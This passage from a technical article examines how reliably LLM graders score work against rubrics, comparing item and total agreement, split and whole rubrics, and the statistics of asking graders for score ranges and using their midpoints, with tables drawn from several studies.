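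Kay and colleagues measured the random part directly. Each of their two models marked 15 of the essays five times, in a new chat each time, and they calculated the standard deviation of the five marks. For ChatGPT-4o, the median standard deviation averaged 3.1 marks over the seven criteria, compared with 1.5 for the weighted total. For GPT-5.1, the figures were 4.1 and 2.0. The totals therefore varied about half as much as a typical item. If the seven items had equal weights and independent errors, the total would have varied 38% as much as a single item. A correlation of about 0.1 between the items' errors would explain the difference, though the rubric's unequal weights could also explain some of it.

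This supports the post's statement that an average varies less than the scores that go into it, but not the stronger claim that an average varies less than a single overall score, because the researchers never asked the models for one.

### Agreement on items and on their sum

Averaging also helps when different people grade the same work. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) used 631 answers by German students to eight tasks in economics and medicine. Two to five trained human raters marked each answer, mostly on yes-or-no items, and a program calculated a total from the item scores. The table compares Krippendorff's alpha among these raters for the items and for the total. It leaves out a preliminary item that checks whether the student made a serious attempt, because the total excludes it.

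| Task | Items | Range of alpha across items | Average alpha of the items | Alpha of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudging | 6 | 0.04 to 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| Pilot strike | 5 | 0.25 to 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Startup | 6 | 0.20 to 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Wind park | 6 | 0.23 to 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Breathing | 15 | 0.08 to 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Eye | 11 | −0.03 to 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Circulation | 19 | −0.02 to 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
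| Middle ear | 19 | 0.03 to 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.75 |

In every task, the raters agreed better on the total than on the average item. On the Nudging task, which asked for arguments about using personalised nudges to save energy, they hardly agreed on whether an answer had a clear conclusion, but their agreement on the total was 0.65. None of the totals reached 0.80, the usual threshold for reliable scores, even with 19 items. One possible reason is that some raters were consistently stricter than others, an error that summing does not cancel.

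The researchers then replaced one human rater at a time with an LLM and checked whether alpha fell. They tried 523 combinations of model, prompt and task, using 15 models that anyone can download and run. For 91 of the 103 scores (95 items and 8 totals), at least one combination did not lower alpha. This is a best case, because only 14.6% of individual tests had that result. It is also weak evidence of accuracy, because if the human raters disagree, an LLM can match their level of agreement without being right.

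Grading each item separately brought no clear gain. In an additional experiment on the Nudging task, the researchers wrote prompts that each covered only one item. For the coherence of the answer, the best of these prompts did slightly better than the prompts that covered all items. For the number of arguments, none of them could replace a human rater without lowering alpha. When the researchers repeated some of the gradings five times at a temperature of 0.8, each model's scores were mostly consistent, though for a few combinations the agreement on some items was lower than expected by chance.

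### Whether the choice of items matters for consistency

The formula assumes that the error is equally large on every item, which is rarely true. Over five runs, GPT-5.1's marks for the bioscience essays had an intraclass correlation of 0.91 for content, its most consistent criterion, and 0.50 for credibility. The weighted total of all seven criteria reached 0.82, lower than content alone. This is evidence against the forum post's claim that the choice of criteria hardly affects consistency.

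Repeated grading of yes-or-no items supports the same conclusion. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), GPT-5 checked code changes five times against each item in rubrics written by other models. Its verdicts differed on 2 out of 100 items written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 9 out of 100 written by the smaller Qwen3-32B. The grader was the same, so the items probably caused the difference, although the two sets of items also covered different samples of tasks.

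A good grader can give almost perfectly repeatable verdicts when the items are narrow. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, each item covers one self-contained point. Claude Opus 4.5 marked 30 answers to questions about software five times, and all five runs agreed on 99.2% of the 510 item verdicts. These verdicts were far more consistent than the overall ratings in the study by Girrbach and colleagues, but a yes-or-no verdict has less room to vary than a score out of 10.

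A developer can also select items by how often graders agree on them. In *CalibratedRubric*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) count how often several LLM graders give an item the same verdict and drop items that fall below a threshold. On one benchmark, this raised agreement with human labels from 0.604 to 0.743 on kappa, a measure that corrects for chance. The improvement may come partly from removing items that anyone would find hard to judge. If those items cover something important, such as the quality of an argument, the remaining rubric gives more consistent scores but measures quality more narrowly.

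### Whether splitting a rubric makes scores more accurate

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in the RAND report *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared split rubrics with a single prompt containing the whole rubric. They tested five models from 2024 and 2025 against expert scores. Each grader ran once at a temperature of 0, so the experiment measures accuracy but not consistency across repeated runs.

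Another model had broken the rubric into criteria and subcriteria for 235 school essays and 596 chatbot responses to harmful requests. The rubric for 48 biology answers was already a list of 1 to 22 points, and the grader checked each point in a separate request. The table gives the mean absolute error as a percentage of the scale.

| Model | Essays: whole / split | Harmful requests: whole / split | Biology: whole / list |
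|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.6 / 18.0 | 13.3 / 38.7 | 26.3 / 15.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.4 / 13.6 | 9.8 / 23.5 | 12.0 / 14.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12.8 / 14.2 | 11.4 / 21.8 | 15.2 / 13.6 |
| GPT-4o | 11.9 / 15.5 | 10.5 / 19.6 | 13.1 / 14.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.9 / 16.7 | 14.6 / 25.1 | 17.5 / 14.8 |

Grading by item made every model less accurate on the essays and the harmful requests, although the difference for GPT-4.1 on essays was negligible. On the biology answers, it helped the three smaller models and slightly hurt the two larger ones. Most of these differences are within the margin of error. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle with many criteria in one prompt. On a fourth benchmark, in which AI agents tried to order DNA from a supplier, grading by item made all five models less accurate.

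These results suggest that more structure does not automatically bring better scores, but the test did not isolate the effect of splitting one request into several. An algorithm had set the subcriteria weights to minimise errors on 85 artificial examples, and those weights may not have suited real answers. The reference scores also favoured the whole rubric, because they were not sums of scores for separate qualities. Experts had given each essay one overall score, and the score for a harmful request was the sum of three people's verdicts on whether the chatbot had complied. Results might differ for rubrics whose human scores are sums of item scores, as in many exams.

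Other comparisons are mixed. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports that models agreed best with human raters on a collection of essays given one overall score. On another collection, where models scored six traits at once, the best setup reached a weighted kappa of only 0.321. The collections differed in their essays as well as their rubrics, so the number of traits may not be the only cause of the lower agreement. Longer instructions helped with overall scores, whereas short keywords usually worked better for separate traits.

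Adding up item scores can introduce errors even if every item is scored correctly. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), rubrics often contain items that depend on one another, which a plain weighted sum doesn't account for. For example, an answer might earn points for clearly interpreting a wrong result. The total would then include points that a human marker would withhold.

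A total can also look accurate when the item marks behind it are not. The human markers of the bioscience essays gave an average total of 66.1. Across the two models and four ways of prompting them, the average LLM total ranged from 3.6 marks below this to 7.3 above, while the averages for individual criteria ranged from 8 marks below the human averages to 16.1 above. The gaps for single essays were much larger, reaching 24 marks on the total and 40 on the criterion for organisation. Marks that were too high on one criterion partly offset marks that were too low on another. Such a total may be good enough for comparing groups of students, but the criterion marks would mislead a student who used them to decide what to improve.

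Separate scores at least make such errors visible, whereas one overall score would hide them. In the chatbot conversations that Rao and Callison-Burch used, the grader caught 70% of the answers that human raters considered too brief but only 14% of those they considered too wordy.

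## Reasons for and against asking for a range

Grading by item shows which criteria cause trouble, but each item score is still a single number. The argument for asking for a range instead is that some items have more than one defensible score. A grader who must give one score picks among them by habit, and habits differ between people and models. The choice is then hidden from anyone reading the score. A range leaves the choice open and shows which scores the grader considered defensible. The evidence is stronger for some parts of this argument than for others.

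### Items with more than one defensible score

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls a rating task indeterminate when more than one rating of the same piece of work can be correct. For example, raters may reasonably disagree about whether a long answer is helpful, and whether a remark is toxic can depend on cultural context. A related workshop paper, *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, distinguishes two causes. An instruction is ambiguous if it gives too little context to tell what its author meant, and vague if it relies on a poorly defined concept, such as "stereotype".

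The second item of the running example received [4,7] because it is unclear whether the answer mentions a steady trend as a reason. The criterion is also vague, since it does not define how specific to the problem a reason must be.

Disagreement between graders does not prove that an item is indeterminate, because some may have read carelessly. Either carelessness or an indeterminate item could explain why the German raters hardly agreed on whether an answer had a clear conclusion. Many items, such as whether an essay cites at least three sources, also have only one right score. On those, a careful grader gives the same number for both ends of the range, and asking for a range neither helps nor harms. The first step of the argument therefore holds for some items in most rubrics, but how many is unknown.

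### What a forced choice conceals

Guerdan and colleagues compare two ways of asking for a rating. The rater either makes a forced choice of one option or marks every option that seems reasonable, producing a "response set".

Suppose 100 people judge whether a comment is toxic, and two LLM graders each judge it 100 times. The people who find both answers reasonable choose "no" when forced to pick one. Grader A rates both answers reasonable as often as the people do, but chooses "yes" in those cases. Grader B never rates both answers reasonable.

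| | Only "yes" is reasonable | Only "no" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Say "yes" when forced | Find "yes" reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30 | 50 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Grader A | 30 | 50 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Grader B | 30 | 70 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

The forced choices make B look perfect and A look too strict, although A shares the people's views exactly. The mistake matters if a website blocks every comment that at least 40% of people could reasonably call toxic. A would block this comment, which is correct given the people's response sets, but B would allow it.

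The model that Guerdan and colleagues use to describe this distortion has two stages:

forced-choice shares = F × E × response-set shares

The response-set shares are the proportions of raters who, on careful reflection, would mark each possible set. The matrix E contains the probabilities that a careless rater marks a different set, and the matrix F contains the probabilities of picking each option from a given set. If no rater is careless, the share of people who say "yes" in the example is 0.30 + 0.20p, where p is the probability that someone who finds both answers reasonable says "yes". This share can range from 30% to 50% depending on how those people habitually choose between the two answers, which has nothing to do with the comment.

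The calculation cannot be reversed without knowing that habit, because a result of 30% "yes" fits the people in the table, grader B, and infinitely many other mixtures. Collecting more forced choices would measure the 30% more precisely but would not show which mixture produced it.

On an ordered scale, a response set without gaps is a score range. A grader who finds 6, 7 and 8 reasonable can write [6,8] without losing information. An item scored in whole numbers from 0 to 10 has 11 possible single scores, 66 possible ranges (counting those with equal bounds) and 2,047 possible response sets. Ranges cannot express most of these sets because they have gaps, but few sets with gaps make sense, since a grader who can defend both a 4 and a 7 can usually defend a 5 and a 6. The item on the final figure is an exception, because its only possible scores are 0 and 10, and the range [0,10] also includes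 the nine impossible scores between them.

### Whether graders settle doubt differently

In their first experiment, Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial LLMs rate toxicity. The usual validation method chooses the LLM whose single ratings agree best with people's single ratings. That LLM performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for indeterminacy. The final version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), covers 11 rating tasks and nine LLMs. In that version, the LLM chosen the usual way performed at most 31% worse.

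"Worse" means worse at two practical tasks. One is filtering, where the grader should allow and block the same outputs people would. The other is estimating how common a property is, such as what share of summaries are fluent.

To measure the graders' habits, Guerdan and colleagues had the LLMs rate each item ten times in each format. They estimated how often an LLM that gave the negative answer when forced also included the positive one in its response set. For the people in the table above, this figure would be 20 out of 70, or 29%. On the fluency of summaries, it ranged from 10% to 53% depending on the LLM. CIP's blog post *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* similarly warns that an LLM asked to choose between two equally good options will tend to favor one.

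The evidence that models differ in their habits is therefore direct, but the evidence about people is indirect because the datasets contained only forced choices by human raters. Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often people hid a second reasonable answer, and tried values across the range they had estimated for the LLMs. How much is lost by using the usual validation depends on this assumption. When people seldom hid a second answer, comparing the full distribution of forced choices by one particular measure worked almost as well as comparing response sets. The gap became substantial only when the rate of hidden answers reached about 20% to 30%.

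Even when the researchers assumed that people's ratings left nothing out, some bad model selections occurred because the LLMs' ratings were still incomplete. For fluency, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on one common measure of agreement, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of the share of fluent summaries. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate.

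In the benchmark for the values of AI agents, the LLM's most common disagreement with the psychologists was giving a 2 where they gave a 1. A difference in habits may also explain this. The psychologists had to give the lower score when in doubt. If the LLM did not follow the same rule, it may have seemed more lenient partly because it gave the higher score when it had the same doubt.

These experiments concern the choice of a grader. They do not test whether an LLM grades more accurately when it can mark several ratings, and they do not use midpoints. They suggest that a developer who asks an LLM for ranges should also collect ranges from the human graders. Otherwise, the LLM's midpoints are compared with human scores that still reflect the human graders' habits. About 100 human ratings collected in both formats were enough to recover most of the benefit.

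### Markers who choose only a level

Exam marking offers a human precedent for less precise scores. In *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, Walland and Benton (2026) studied essays from GCSE English Language, an exam that students in England usually take at 16. The ordinary mark scheme describes levels of performance that each cover a few marks, and the marker has to choose a single mark. In what Walland and Benton call levels-only marking, the marker chooses only the level. Level 4 for technical accuracy, for example, covers marks 13 to 16, so as a range it would be [13,16], with a midpoint of 14.5.

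Ten experienced markers used this method on 150 essays, and five of them marked each essay. They chose a level from 0 to 6 for content and organisation and from 0 to 4 for technical accuracy, and the sum was the score. In other parts of the study, markers compared essays in pairs or ranked them in groups of ten. To check whether the scores reflected more than performance on one essay, the researchers correlated them with the same students' marks for a similar essay in another exam.

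| Method | Markers per essay | Reliability | Correlation with the other essay | Marking hours for 1,000 essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mark scheme | 1 | 0.61 to 0.73 (from earlier studies) | 0.63 | 149 |
| Levels only | 1 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 52 |
| Levels only | 2 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 104 |
| Levels only | 3 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 157 |
| Levels only | 5 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 261 |

With one marker, leaving out the exact mark hardly changed the correlation and cut the marking time by about two thirds. The time comparison is rough because the full marks came from the real exam in 2019 and the levels came from an experiment with less pressure. Still, the markers seem to have spent much of their time choosing an exact mark, which added little information.

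The improvement with more markers comes from averaging. If one marker has a reliability of 0.63, the standard formula gives the average of n markers a reliability of 0.63n / (1 + 0.63(n − 1)). It predicts 0.77 for two markers, 0.84 for three and 0.90 for five, almost exactly what Walland and Benton found. Levels-only marking helped by saving time that could go to extra markers. An LLM would not save time this way, since a range takes slightly more text than a single score.

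However, levels are fixed bands, so a marker who hesitates between level 3 and level 4 still has to choose one. The study therefore supports giving up some precision, but it provides little evidence about letting graders express doubt.

### Survey answers given as intervals

Survey researchers have tested the more direct equivalent by letting people answer with an interval whose width they choose. In *The Dirichlet Dual Response Model*, Kloft, Hartmann and colleagues (2023) argue that ordinary scales make people condense a whole distribution into one value and so lose its spread. Instead, they propose a slider with two handles, one for each bound.

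In *Capturing Richer Information* (Ellerby, Wagner and Broomell, 2020), 40 people, mostly from the University of Nottingham, answered 63 questions by drawing an ellipse on a scale, whose ends marked the bounds of their range. In the first task, they only copied ranges from a chart of pets' life expectancies. Their midpoints had an average correlation of 0.97 with the chart, and their widths 0.89, so they understood the format after brief instructions.

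In the second task, which involved real doubt, people saw five rows of seven marbles, some of them hidden, and estimated how many in each row were blue. When the rows visibly differed, the widths of their ranges grew in proportion to the difference. When marbles were hidden, the widths grew only about four fifths as fast as the missing information warranted, an example of the overconfidence common in stated ranges. When the rows differed and marbles were also hidden, the widths grew by less than the two effects combined.

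In the third task, the wording or the pictures were unclear. People drew wider intervals when rating how well an invented word described them than when rating a familiar one. They also drew wider intervals for questions that asked about two things at once, such as liking both cooking and eating. In the closest parallel to a vague rubric, they counted blue marbles under three conditions. On a scale of 100, the average width was 1.9 when every marble had a plain colour, 10.3 when the colours shaded from blue into green, and 20.6 when some marbles were partly blue and the question did not say whether those counted.

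People can therefore use widths to report doubt, and they do not seem to mind the extra work. Ellerby and colleagues' participants rated the range format 4.18 out of 5 on average for ease of use. In *A comparison of scale attributes between interval-valued and semantic differential scales*, a marketing study, respondents liked interval and ordinary scales equally, and the results for speed of use favoured the interval scales. So it looks feasible to collect ranges from human graders, as validation requires. LLMs may use ranges differently, because their stated bounds come from a different process.

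### Room to hedge

A grader that can give ranges can use a wide one to avoid judging a difficult item. If it returned [0,10] for every such item, it would award half marks each time, and the scores of weak and strong answers would move closer together. The final score doesn't penalize wide ranges, because it uses only their midpoints.

However, a grader can also hedge with a single score, by giving a 5 whenever it is unsure. The framework by Rao and Callison-Burch includes an instruction not to do this. Ellerby and colleagues point out that the middle of an ordinary scale can mean either a neutral answer or "don't know". With ranges, a neutral answer is [5,5] and "don't know" is [0,10], so a developer can set a maximum width and have a person mark any item whose range is wider.

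Hedging would be a serious problem if some graders gave wide ranges whatever the question. The evidence from people is mostly reassuring. University of Marburg's *New Preprint on Discriminant Validity of Interval Response Formats* (2024) summarises a study that found no strong general tendency toward wide or narrow answers when people gave intervals on several kinds of task. Kloft, Siepe and Heck (2025), in *The Interval Consensus Model*, add that the tasks included forecasts of votes, health risks and the meaning of words such as "likely", and that interval widths correlated mostly within a task rather than across tasks.

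Marking a rubric is a single task, though, so a habit could still affect all its items. On the marble task, Ellerby and colleagues found large differences between people's usual widths, with a standard deviation of 16.5% of the scale, but their usual midpoints differed by only 1.8%. This suggests that cautious and bold people often centre their intervals in nearly the same place, so a difference in caution would usually change the midpoint little. It can change the midpoint more near the ends of the scale, where an interval has more room to widen on one side than the other. A bold grader might give a very good answer [9,9] and a cautious one [7,10], which lowers the midpoint from 9 to 8.5.

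### Doubt about the work or about the rubric

The marble experiments also show a weakness of ranges. Missing information, real variation and unclear wording all widened the intervals, so the width alone does not show the cause. On a rubric item, a width of 3 could come from an unclear sentence by the student or an unclear criterion by the developer, so it does not show which of them needs to revise.

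Comparing an item's ranges across many answers helps to show whether a wide range comes from the criterion or from the answer. Suppose the ranges for one item have widths of 3, 3, 4, 3 and 3 on five answers, and those for another have widths of 0, 1, 0, 7 and 0. The first criterion is probably vague, or asks for a judgment that the grader cannot make, while the second works well except on one puzzling answer. Ellerby and colleagues propose a similar use in surveys, where unusually wide intervals in a trial run could identify questions that need rewriting.

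This check misses any ambiguity that graders do not notice. Ellerby and colleagues asked about a recycling rate of 10% that "increased by 50%", which can mean a rise to 15% or to 60%. Most people seem to have assumed one meaning and drawn a narrow interval around it. The average interval was three times as wide as for an unambiguous question, but the difference was not statistically significant. The ambiguity showed in the positions of the intervals, which differed between people. Two LLM graders could likewise return narrow ranges as far apart as [2,3] and [8,9] for the same item, so a developer has to compare ranges between graders as well as look at their widths.

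The midpoint also means something different in each of the two uses of intervals in these experiments. Ellerby and colleagues illustrate the two uses with dice. The total of two dice about to be thrown lies in [2,12] and only one number will be right, whereas the numbers on the faces of one die are [1,6] and all of them are right. Kloft and colleagues make the same distinction for words such as "often", which might properly refer to any probability from 60% to 80%. If a range of [6,8] means that one unknown score is right, 7 is an estimate of it and can be wrong. If 6, 7 and 8 are all acceptable, 7 is a conventional choice among them, and a human mark of 6 would not show that the grader had made an error.

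### Whether a clearer rubric would be better

If vague criteria cause much of the doubt, it may be better to rewrite them than to record the doubt as a range. Guerdan and colleagues first recommend specifying the task fully whenever possible, for example by adding a "maybe" option and telling raters when to use it. They use response sets only where this fails. In the running example, the developer could state that a reason counts as specific only if the answer explicitly connects it to the choice of method. Mentioning a steady trend would then earn no extra points, and the range might shrink from [4,7] to [5,5].

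A more detailed rubric has limits, however. Walland and Benton report that English exam boards have long relied on detailed mark schemes, training and monitoring, with less success than the boards had hoped. They also report that markers still disagree more on essays worth more marks. Very detailed schemes can also encourage teachers to focus on whatever earns marks. Guerdan and colleagues think it is hard to remove all indeterminacy from subjective qualities such as helpfulness.

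Some rules also produce agreement without making the scores more accurate. Suppose graders are unsure whether each of ten items deserves 1 or 2 points. If they all follow a rule to give the lower score, they will all give a total of 10. But if 2 is the right score half the time, the right total averages 15, so their totals are 5 points too low on average. Adding the midpoints of the ranges would give 15.

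It makes sense to rewrite the criteria first and use ranges for the doubt that remains. Ranges from a trial run can show which criteria to rewrite, and rewriting them well will reduce the need for ranges.

### What remains when only the midpoint counts

The argument for ranges starts from the fact that a single score loses information, but a program that keeps only the midpoint loses that information too. The response-set method of Guerdan and colleagues avoids this loss by comparing, for every option, the share of raters who find it reasonable. Their results therefore don't directly support scoring by midpoints alone.

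The remaining reason to ask for a range is that it can reduce the effect of graders' habits. Suppose two graders both find 6, 7 and 8 defensible, but one tends to give the lowest defensible score and the other the highest. With single scores, they differ by 2 points on this item and perhaps in the same direction on many others. With ranges, both return [6,8], so both midpoints are 7. This helps only if graders agree more closely on the bounds than on a single score. If the first grader returns [5,7] and the second [7,9], their habits have affected the bounds, and the midpoints still differ by 2.

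Instead of asking for a range, a developer could also try to remove the habit by telling the grader to give the middle score whenever several are defensible. A grader that followed this instruction perfectly would produce the same total as one that returned ranges, apart from rounding. With ranges, though, a program does the arithmetic, and the developer can check whether the grader considered more than one score. A fair test of ranges would therefore compare them with single scores given under this instruction as well as with ordinary single scores.

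## When a midpoint is more reliable than a single score

When an LLM grader marks the same answer twice, either bound of its range may change, and the midpoint moves by half the sum of the two changes. It rises by half a point if only the lower bound rises by one point, and by a full point if both bounds do. A midpoint can therefore vary less than a single score, but only if the two bounds don't move together too closely.

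### Random errors in the two bounds

Let b² be the variance of the error in each bound, p² the variance of the error in a single score, and r the correlation between the errors in the two bounds of one item (earlier, r stood for the correlation between different items). The midpoint is half the sum of the bounds, so

variance of the midpoint = (b² + b² + 2rb²)/4 = b²(1 + r)/2

The midpoint varies less than a single score if its variance is below p², the variance of a single score. The average of two independent single scores has a variance of p²/2, so the midpoint's variance must be below p²/2 to vary less than that average.

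| r | Variance of the midpoint | Beats one single score if | Beats the average of two if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 b² | b is below 1.41p | b is below p |
| 0.5 | 0.75 b² | b is below 1.15p | b is below 0.82p |
| 1 | b² | b is below p | b is below 0.71p |

If each bound is as noisy as a single score and their errors are uncorrelated, the midpoint of one range is as reliable as the average of two single scores and takes half the requests. The midpoint then has half the error variance of a single score. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls by only a quarter, and at a correlation of 1 it doesn't fall at all.

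An average of single scores soon becomes more reliable than a midpoint as more scores are added. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026), the grader produces eight replies to one API call, and a program averages their scores. This cuts the random variance to p²/8. With b equal to p, a midpoint could match that only if r were −0.75, which would mean that the grader usually lowers one bound when it raises the other.

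Suppose a grader marks the second item of the running example five times. Both bounds have a variance of 0.5 in each row below, but the variance of the midpoint differs greatly between rows.

| What changes between runs | Five ranges | r | Variance of the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position only | [4,7], [5,8], [4,7], [3,6], [4,7] | 1 | 0.5 |
| Each bound separately | [4,7], [5,7], [4,8], [3,7], [4,6] | 0 | 0.25 |
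| Width only | [4,7], [5,6], [4,7], [3,8], [4,7] | −1 | 0 |

A developer can measure r for a given grader this way, although five runs give only a rough figure. For ranges that a model states, r is probably well above zero, because the model bases both bounds on the same evidence and writes the second after the first. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, had models give five estimates of a probability in one reply, and warns against treating them as independent samples for the same reason.

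Jhang's experiments also show that asking a model for more numbers can change the numbers it gives. When the prompt asked for a weight with each estimate, the average error on problems with a known answer rose by 2.75 percentage points in one task and 2.05 in another. Applying the weights to estimates the model had already written changed the errors by less than 0.1 points, so the weighting itself did not cause the rise. These were probability problems rather than grading, but the results are a reason not to assume that b is as small as p.

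In the best case for ranges, a grader treats 6, 7 and 8 as equally defensible and gives one at random on each run. Its single scores have a variance of 2/3, while its range could be [6,8] every time, with a constant midpoint of 7. In the worst case, the grader always gives 7, so p² is zero and a range can only add noise. Some recent models are close to the worst case. Gemini 3 Flash repeated 99% of its marks on the psychology essays, which leaves little random error to remove.

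The formula also applies to lasting differences between graders. A strict grader tends to lower both bounds, which pushes r toward 1, so the midpoint keeps most of the strictness. The midpoint's bias is the average of the two bounds' biases. If a grader makes every range too narrow by one point at each end, the two biases cancel. Symmetric overconfidence therefore does not bias the midpoint, although it leaves more correct scores outside the range.

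### Rounding

A grader limited to whole numbers has to write 6 even if its best estimate is 6.4. If the rounding error is equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5, its variance is 1/12, so its standard deviation is 0.29 points. A midpoint averages the rounding errors of the low and high ends of the range. If those errors are independent, the midpoint's rounding variance is (1/12 + 1/12)/4 = 1/24, so its standard deviation is 0.20 points.

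Whether the errors are independent depends on the width before rounding. If it is always a whole number, both bounds round in the same direction by the same amount. For example, 4.4 and 7.4 become 4 and 7, so the midpoint falls from 5.9 to 5.5, and the rounding variance remains 1/12. Half-point widths are better than independence. With a width of 2.5, the bounds 4.4 and 6.9 become 4 and 7, and the midpoint moves only from 5.65 to 5.5. If f is the fractional part of the width, the general result is

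rounding variance of the midpoint = (1 − 3f(1 − f))/12

This is 1/12 for f = 0 and 1/48 for f = 0.5, and it averages 1/24 if all values of f are equally likely.

Using the midpoint reduces rounding error only slightly when each item is scored from 0 to 10. If the two bounds are rounded independently, the standard deviation of the rounding error in the total of four items falls from 0.58 to 0.41 points out of 40. The gain is larger on coarse scales. The Brazilian exam allows only multiples of 40 on each of five criteria, so the standard deviation would fall from about 26 to 18 points out of 1,000. These figures assume that the right score can lie between the permitted values, as the average of several experts' scores often does. The midpoint has no such advantage on an item that awards one point for each correct source, because the right score is always a whole number.

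### The ends of the scale

A range can't extend above full marks or below zero. If a grader is uncertain by one point about a perfect item, it gives [9,10], and the midpoint is 9.5. Ten such items total 95 instead of 100. With the same uncertainty, ten worthless items each get [0,1] and total 5 instead of 0. This shrinks the usable scale from 0–100 to 5–95.

| Doubt on each item | Total for ten perfect items | Total for ten worthless items |
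|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 |
| 1 point | 95 | 5 |
| 2 points | 90 | 10 |
| 3 points | 85 | 15 |

Scores near the ends of the scale also move closer together. If the grader is unsure by 3 points in either direction, items that deserve 8, 9 and 10 receive [5,10], [6,10] and [7,10], because ranges stop at 10. Their midpoints are 7.5, 8 and 8.5, so the two-point difference between the lowest and highest shrinks to one. An item that deserves 5 receives [2,8], and its midpoint is still 5.

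Random errors in the midpoint also shrink near the ends of the scale. If the upper bound is always 10, only the lower bound can vary, and the variance of the midpoint is b²/4. A developer who checked only how well repeated runs agree would see an improvement at the top of the scale, where the midpoints are too low.

Whether 9.5 is an error depends on whether average or individual scores matter. Suppose half the items that receive [9,10] deserve a 9 and half deserve a 10. The midpoint is then right on average, while a score of 10 would be half a point too high. But a student whose ten items are all perfect gets 95 if each receives [9,10], and so misses a grade that requires 96. Accuracy on average suits a developer who compares two AI systems, but the error in each student's score matters more in an exam.

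Stretching the scale afterwards does not solve this, because the grader's doubt differs between answers. A formula that turned 95 into 100 and 5 into 0 would also turn a perfect score given with no doubt into 105.6. It is better to allow a lower bound below full marks only when the grader can name a fault in the answer, and an upper bound above zero only when it can name something that earns credit. LLM graders already give single marks too close to the middle of the scale, and using midpoints without these rules could make this worse.

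### Doubt that leans to one side

Suppose the grader assigns an 80% chance to full credit on the all-or-nothing fourth item of the running example. The expected score for that item is then 0.8 × 10 = 8, but its range is still [0,10], with a midpoint of 5. The expected total is 7 + 5.5 + 9.5 + 8 = 30, whereas the midpoint method gives 27.

The cost of this error follows from a general rule. For any fixed score c,

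average squared error = variance of the right score + (mean of the right score − c)²

Suppose an all-or-nothing item is worth 10 points and the answer has an 80% chance of earning them. The variance is 16, so a score of 8, the mean, has an average squared error of 16. The error is 16 + 3² = 25 for the midpoint of 5 and 16 + 2² = 20 for a guess of 10. On any item like this, guessing the likelier outcome has a lower average squared error than the midpoint when the chance of that outcome is above 75%.

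The gap between the mean and the midpoint is usually much smaller on items with many possible scores. Suppose the range is [4,7], the most likely score is 6, and the probability falls in a straight line to zero at each end. The mean is then (4 + 6 + 7)/3 = 5.67, close to the midpoint of 5.5. With this triangular shape, the gap is never more than a sixth of the range's width.

One of Jhang's examples shows how easily uncertainty becomes lopsided near the end of a scale. GPT-6.1 Sol estimated the chance that a keen birdwatcher both drives a long-haul truck for a living and belongs to a birdwatching club. Its five estimates ran from 0.5% to 5%. Their average, using the model's own weights, was 1.9%, close to the 2% it gave when asked for one number. A range from the lowest estimate to the highest would have had a midpoint of 2.75%.

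Over many items, such gaps cancel if the deserved score is above the midpoint on some items and below it on others, but they add up if it falls on the same side each time, as it might for a strong student whose doubtful items mostly deserve full credit.

### What the midpoint does guarantee

If the right score lies within the range, the midpoint has the smallest worst-case error of any score. For a range from l to u, a score c can be wrong by as much as c − l or u − c, whichever is larger. Moving c away from the middle reduces one of these and increases the other, so the larger one is smallest at the midpoint, where both equal half the width of the range. The three candidate scores for the fourth item compare as follows.

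| Score given | Average squared error at an 80% chance | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (midpoint) | 25 | 5 |
| 8 (mean) | 16 | 8 |
| 10 (most likely score) | 20 | 10 |

The guarantee also holds for totals. In the running example, the midpoint total of 27 can be off by at most 8 points, half the width of the summed range from 19 to 35.

*Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) describes a closely related result for missing data. Suppose a researcher wants to predict an outcome between 0 and 1 but can observe it for only part of a population. Without any assumption about the unobserved part, the population average could lie anywhere in an interval. If the researcher knows this interval, predicting its midpoint minimises the maximum regret, where regret is the extra squared error compared with the best possible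 prediction.

The same reasoning applies to an item that the grader cannot assess. In the running example, half marks on the fourth item gave 67.5%, and leaving the item out gave 73%. If the other three items deserve their midpoints, the right result lies between 55% and 80%, so half marks are wrong by at most 12.5 percentage points, but leaving the item out could be wrong by as much as 18. Dominitz and Manski point out that ignoring missing data makes sense if the missing data resemble the observed data. So leaving the item out is reasonable if the student probably did about as well on it as on the rest, and half marks are safer if nobody can tell how the student did.

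The midpoint also equals the mean, and so has the smallest average squared error, when the uncertainty is symmetric around it, as when every score in the range is equally likely. Sheng and colleagues recommend midpoints partly for this reason. They also call the midpoint the minimum-variance estimate of the right score even when it is biased. If this means that it has the smallest squared error, it isn't true in general, and the 25 and 16 in the table are a counterexample. They also argue that a midpoint should be more accurate than the model's original score because it comes from an interval shorter than the whole scale. But the same argument applies to every number in that interval, often including the original score.

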